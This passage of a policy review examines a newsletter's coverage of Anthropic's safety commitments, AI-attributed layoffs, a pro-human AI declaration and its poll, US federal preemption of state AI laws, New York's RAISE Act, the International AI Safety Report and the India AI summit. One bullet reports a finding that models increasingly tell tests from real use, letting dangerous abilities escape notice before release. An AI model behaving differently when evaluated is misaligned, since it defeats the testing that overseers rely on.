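Blair replied with the argument about a race to the bottom. Chris Painter of METR had a different worry. He told *TIME* he feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Both objections assume that a firm promise by one company can restrain that company, and perhaps its rivals, when competition is fierce. Anthropic rewrote its promise under pressure, which is evidence against the idea that such a promise can restrain the company that makes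 it.

Later events only partly fit Blair's account of a "vicious cycle". On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company therefore did slow down by choice, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time, which is the weakness Blair saw in "voluntary restraint".

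### Layoffs

The lead story in #70 begins with the claim that companies such as Amazon and Meta were planning to cut tens of thousands of jobs, "citing increased productivity with AI". Blair and colleagues gave figures for four companies, whose own explanations differed.

| Company | Cut reported in #70 | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Over 15,000 jobs, about 20% | It had announced nothing. Reuters reported the plan from unnamed sources, and Meta called the report speculative. |
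| Amazon | 16,000 jobs in January; 10% of corporate staff with earlier rounds | It wanted fewer layers of management and less bureaucracy. |
| Atlassian | About 1,600 jobs, 10% | It wanted to fund investment in AI and sales, and AI had changed the roles it needed. |
| Block | About 4,000 jobs, 40% | AI tools and smaller teams had changed how the company could work. |

Only Block clearly fits the opening claim. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, described the cut as nearly half the company, which explains the story's bold line about "almost half of some companies". The worst error is about Amazon. Blair and colleagues described its cuts as "reductions that the company attributes to AI", but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that AI was not really the cause at that point when discussing the previous round, in October 2025. Together, the two rounds cut about 30,000 of Amazon's roughly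 350,000 corporate jobs, or just under 9 percent.

Meta's plan to cut staff had more to do with AI, but Reuters linked it to the cost of AI infrastructure as well as to expected gains in efficiency. The plan therefore doesn't necessarily show that Meta has software that can do the work of the people it lays off.

Blair and colleagues did include the objection that companies exaggerate AI's role in routine layoffs to appeal to investors. AI's role in Block's layoffs, for example, is hard to judge. The company's workforce had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, so Dorsey would have had reason to cut jobs even without AI.

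The newsletter relied on a Stanford study for its claim that AI had been "causing consistent cuts" among early-career software engineers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records covering millions of US workers to compare employment across age groups in jobs more and less exposed to AI, adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. The first version, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. It also found that employment of software developers that age was nearly 20 percent below its peak.

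This is good evidence that young workers in exposed jobs were losing ground, but weaker evidence for "cuts", because the study measured how many people had jobs, and that number also falls when companies stop hiring. This kind of comparison also can't prove that AI was the cause.

The newsletter was right that AI was automating software engineering quickly. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing. The newsletter also observed that AI scored low on tests of knowledge work in general, but this quickly became outdated. On the Remote Labor Index, which CAIS helped to build, the best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

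The story ends by suggesting that more than 20 percent of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area might be laid off in 2026, a "great depression-level downturn". California publishes layoff notices by employer and worksite rather than by occupation, so its list cannot confirm or refute the figure. Federal surveys count well over 100,000 software developers in the San Francisco and San Jose areas, so the forecast implies more than 20,000 layoffs among them in a year. The four companies' cuts fall far short of supporting that forecast. They total about 37,000, but that includes every kind of job worldwide. Amazon is based in Seattle and Atlassian in Sydney, and Meta's share was only a reported plan.

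The comparison with the Depression is also wrong. The Depression's unemployment rate of about 25 percent measures how many people were out of work at one time. In ordinary years, US employers lay off about 1 percent of their workers every month, or roughly 12 percent a year, and many of those people soon find other jobs. Losing 20 percent of engineering jobs in a year would be bad, but engineers' unemployment rate would approach Depression levels only if few of those laid off found new work.

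## What did it say about state laws, the International AI Safety Report and the India summit?

CAIS mentioned state AI laws only in one-sentence items, and it did not mention the International AI Safety Report or the India AI Impact Summit. Its only main story on how the public should govern civilian AI, in #70, was about an open letter.

### The pro-human open letter

A coalition of unions, faith groups, researchers and political figures released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Max Tegmark helped coordinate it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). He chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is marked "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026", so the text probably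 came from a meeting there.

The declaration has five principles, each with six or seven specific demands. In #70, the Center for AI Safety summarized all five principles fairly but left out the demands most likely to cause disagreement.

| Principle | Summary in #70 | A demand it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | Human authority, the ability to shut AI down, avoiding certain dangerous technologies | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
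| Avoiding Concentration of Power | No monopolies, shared benefits | No government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the Human Experience | Protection from manipulative AI, labels on bots, no addictive design | Safety tests for chatbots before release, as for drugs |
| Human Agency and Liberty | Trustworthy AI that empowers people | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | Developers responsible for harm, independent safety standards | Criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm |

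The most serious omission is the declaration's ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. CAIS reduced it to "avoiding specific dangerous technologies", so a reader could think the declaration was only a set of consumer protections. It would also forbid what Tegmark said a few very powerful companies are openly trying to build.

CAIS accurately called the signatories "a large bipartisan coalition". They include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed. CAIS counted more than 40 organizations in March, and by December the declaration's website gave totals of 313 organizations and 908 individuals. The number of organizations is a poor measure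 of support, because the published list includes a travel website and many tiny businesses, and some names appear twice. CAIS is not on the list.

Some signatories had reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US labor federation, supported "the spirit" of the principles but added its own statement warning against the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. CAIS mentioned neither reservation and gave no opposing view, whereas Dawn noted that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

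### The poll released with the letter

CAIS wrote that polling included with the declaration showed Americans favor "safety over speed of AI development". It did not mention that the poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which had helped organize the declaration and was running an $8 million advertising campaign on the same theme. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Its note on methods does not name a polling firm.

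The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) contains the full survey questions. The survey first asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, Statement A combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection of children, privacy rights and corporate accountability. Statement B combined fast progress, few rules, narrow liability and trust in markets. Eighty percent chose Statement A, 10 percent chose Statement B and 10 percent were unsure. Statement A was the choice of 89 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73 percent of Trump voters.

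The survey's wording helped produce these lopsided results. Someone who wanted strict protection for children and light rules for developers had to accept one whole package or answer "not sure". Respondents then rated individual principles without seeing any counterargument, which tends to raise agreement. Support still varied by principle. While 83 percent agreed that powerful AI must have an off-switch, 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, the lowest figure for any of the seven principles on human control. Another 24 percent weren't sure about that prohibition.

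The poll is therefore good evidence that voters of both parties like the declaration's general aims, but weaker evidence that they would give something up for them, as "safety over speed" implies. The Future of Life Institute also overstated its own results, announcing that "more than eight in ten" voters wanted companies held accountable for harms, when the figure on the accountability question was 72 percent.

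### The executive order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before the quarter began, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. CAIS led issue #67, *Trump’s preemption executive order*, with the news six days later. The story's heading, "Executive Order Blocks State AI Laws", was wrong, but CAIS correctly wrote below it that the order "cannot unilaterally override state laws". Under the US Constitution, a federal statute, or a rule that an agency makes under one, can override a state law, but a president's instructions to the executive branch cannot.

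Trump had turned to an executive order because Congress would not act. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) recalled that a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation had failed in Congress earlier in 2025. Issue #67 reported that preemption had also been dropped from the annual defense bill.

In the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance hard, above all for start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. He gave federal officials three main ways to put pressure on the states:

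- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general was to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for instance on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and cut off those states from part of a federal broadband program. Other agencies would consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
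- **Agency rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety, data centers or the states' own use of AI.

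CAIS described all of this well in #67, except that it exaggerated the funding restriction. It wrote that states with offending laws would be ineligible for "federal broadband funding", but the order covers only "non-deployment funds" (the money left for purposes other than building networks), and only as far as federal law allows.

### What happened from January to March

Several of the order's deadlines fell within the quarter, and CAIS reported on none of them.

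| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form the task force | 10 January | Formed on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: identify onerous state laws | 11 March | Missed the deadline |
| FTC: issue a policy statement | 11 March | Asked for comments on a draft on 1 July |
| White House advisers: recommend a law to Congress | None | Published a framework on 20 March |

The largest of these events was the framework, in which the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). CAIS published #70 four days later without mentioning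 the framework, though the issue included an item on a possible executive order against Anthropic.

California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January. Issue #68 had no item on any state law, though it covered China's draft rules for companion apps.

In #69 the Center for AI Safety reported that the White House had pressed Republican lawmakers in Utah to drop a bill "aiming to reduce cyber risks and protect children". House Bill 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. In February the White House told Utah's senators that it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it unfixable. The legislature adjourned in early March without passing it.

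The Utah episode deserved more than a sentence. The order lets federal officials sue a state or withhold money from it after it passes a law, but in Republican-run Utah the White House helped stop a bill before it passed. The bill dealt partly with child safety, which Trump had told his advisers to leave to the states. CAIS also reported in #69 that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had moved the other way by telling his agencies to cooperate with the Future of Life Institute on child safety. CAIS did not connect the two stories, or mention in #70 that the same institute was behind the open letter.

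Issue #70 had one item on state law, about Oregon's SB 1546. CAIS wrote that Oregon had "passed" the bill, which makes companies tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. CAIS did not say whether the governor had signed it, and left out the bill's more demanding parts, which require chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and allow people harmed by violations to sue.

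### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example of a story that CAIS began covering but did not follow to the end. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. It would have required them to follow safety protocols and hold back any model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill and predicted that it would drive start-ups out of New York. The bill's sponsors replied that it applied only to the largest companies.

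In #67, CAIS told readers that Hochul might veto New York's RAISE Act. She signed it within days, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million. But the act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

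CAIS had six weeks to include this outcome in #68 but didn't mention it there or in the next two issues. Anyone who relied on the newsletter would still have thought at the end of March that a veto was possible. The outcome fit a broader judgment in #67, where CAIS called 2025 "a year of high effort and low yield" in which major state bills either failed or passed in weaker form. That low opinion of state efforts might explain why CAIS gave them so little space afterward, but it has never said so.

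### Preemption in December 2026

No federal statute yet overrides state AI laws in general, but the administration has kept trying to override them without one. In its July draft, the FTC argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. It reasoned that a developer who changes a model's truthful answers to satisfy a state would be deceiving customers under federal law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, had made the same objection to the president's order in December 2025.

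Pressure on the states has had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before any court had decided the cases, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving notice to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's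 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Trahan then rewrote the plan. Her outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter. One difficulty, Broadband Breakfast pointed out, is that someone must decide whether a given state law is "more protective". Two more frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would also leave stronger state laws alone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so a law that simply overrides state rules now looks unlikely.

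### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February 2026. Governments commissioned the series at the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, to get a shared account of the science. The report covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, but does not recommend particular policies. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the first name on the pro-human declaration. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio confirmed to *TIME* that the United States had declined to back this edition.

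Four of its findings bear directly on the newsletter's subjects:

- AI had improved quickly in mathematics, coding and independent work, but unevenly, so that systems capable of very hard problems still failed at some easy ones.
- Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes it easier for dangerous abilities to escape notice before release.
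- Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such commitments remained voluntary.

The last finding would have given useful context in #69, where Blair wrote about Anthropic's policy as part of an industry trend. The third finding rests on controlled tests instead of viral posts, so it would have strengthened the Moltbook story in #68 if it had appeared in time.

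### The India AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, and kept its exhibition open for another day. It was the first in a developing country. About 20 heads of state or government came, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Indian officials counted more than half a million visitors.

Nearly 90 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed a nonbinding closing declaration. It deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, training and economic development. Leading AI companies voluntarily committed to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Companies also announced very large investments in Indian data centers.

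Safety was the main subject of the Bletchley summit but only one of seven themes in New Delhi, where it was called "Safe and Trusted AI". The New Delhi declaration put no limits on frontier models.

### Why CAIS may have left them out

Issues #68, #69 and #70 don't mention the International AI Safety Report or the India summit, even in the brief items. Timing may have played a part. The report came out the day after #68, more than five weeks before #69. By the time #69 came out, the summit had been over for three weeks and the Anthropic dispute was dominating the news. But timing cannot fully explain the omission, since #69 included other items that were about four weeks old. CAIS had also covered the Bletchley summit in 2023, in the headline of #25.

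CAIS does not seem to have covered the report or the summit later. None of the headlines of its 2026 issues up to #85 mentions either, although a headline would not reveal a brief item. The five AI Frontiers articles that CAIS promoted during the quarter were about catastrophe bonds, memory-chip exports, Chinese start-ups, automation and the war in Ukraine.
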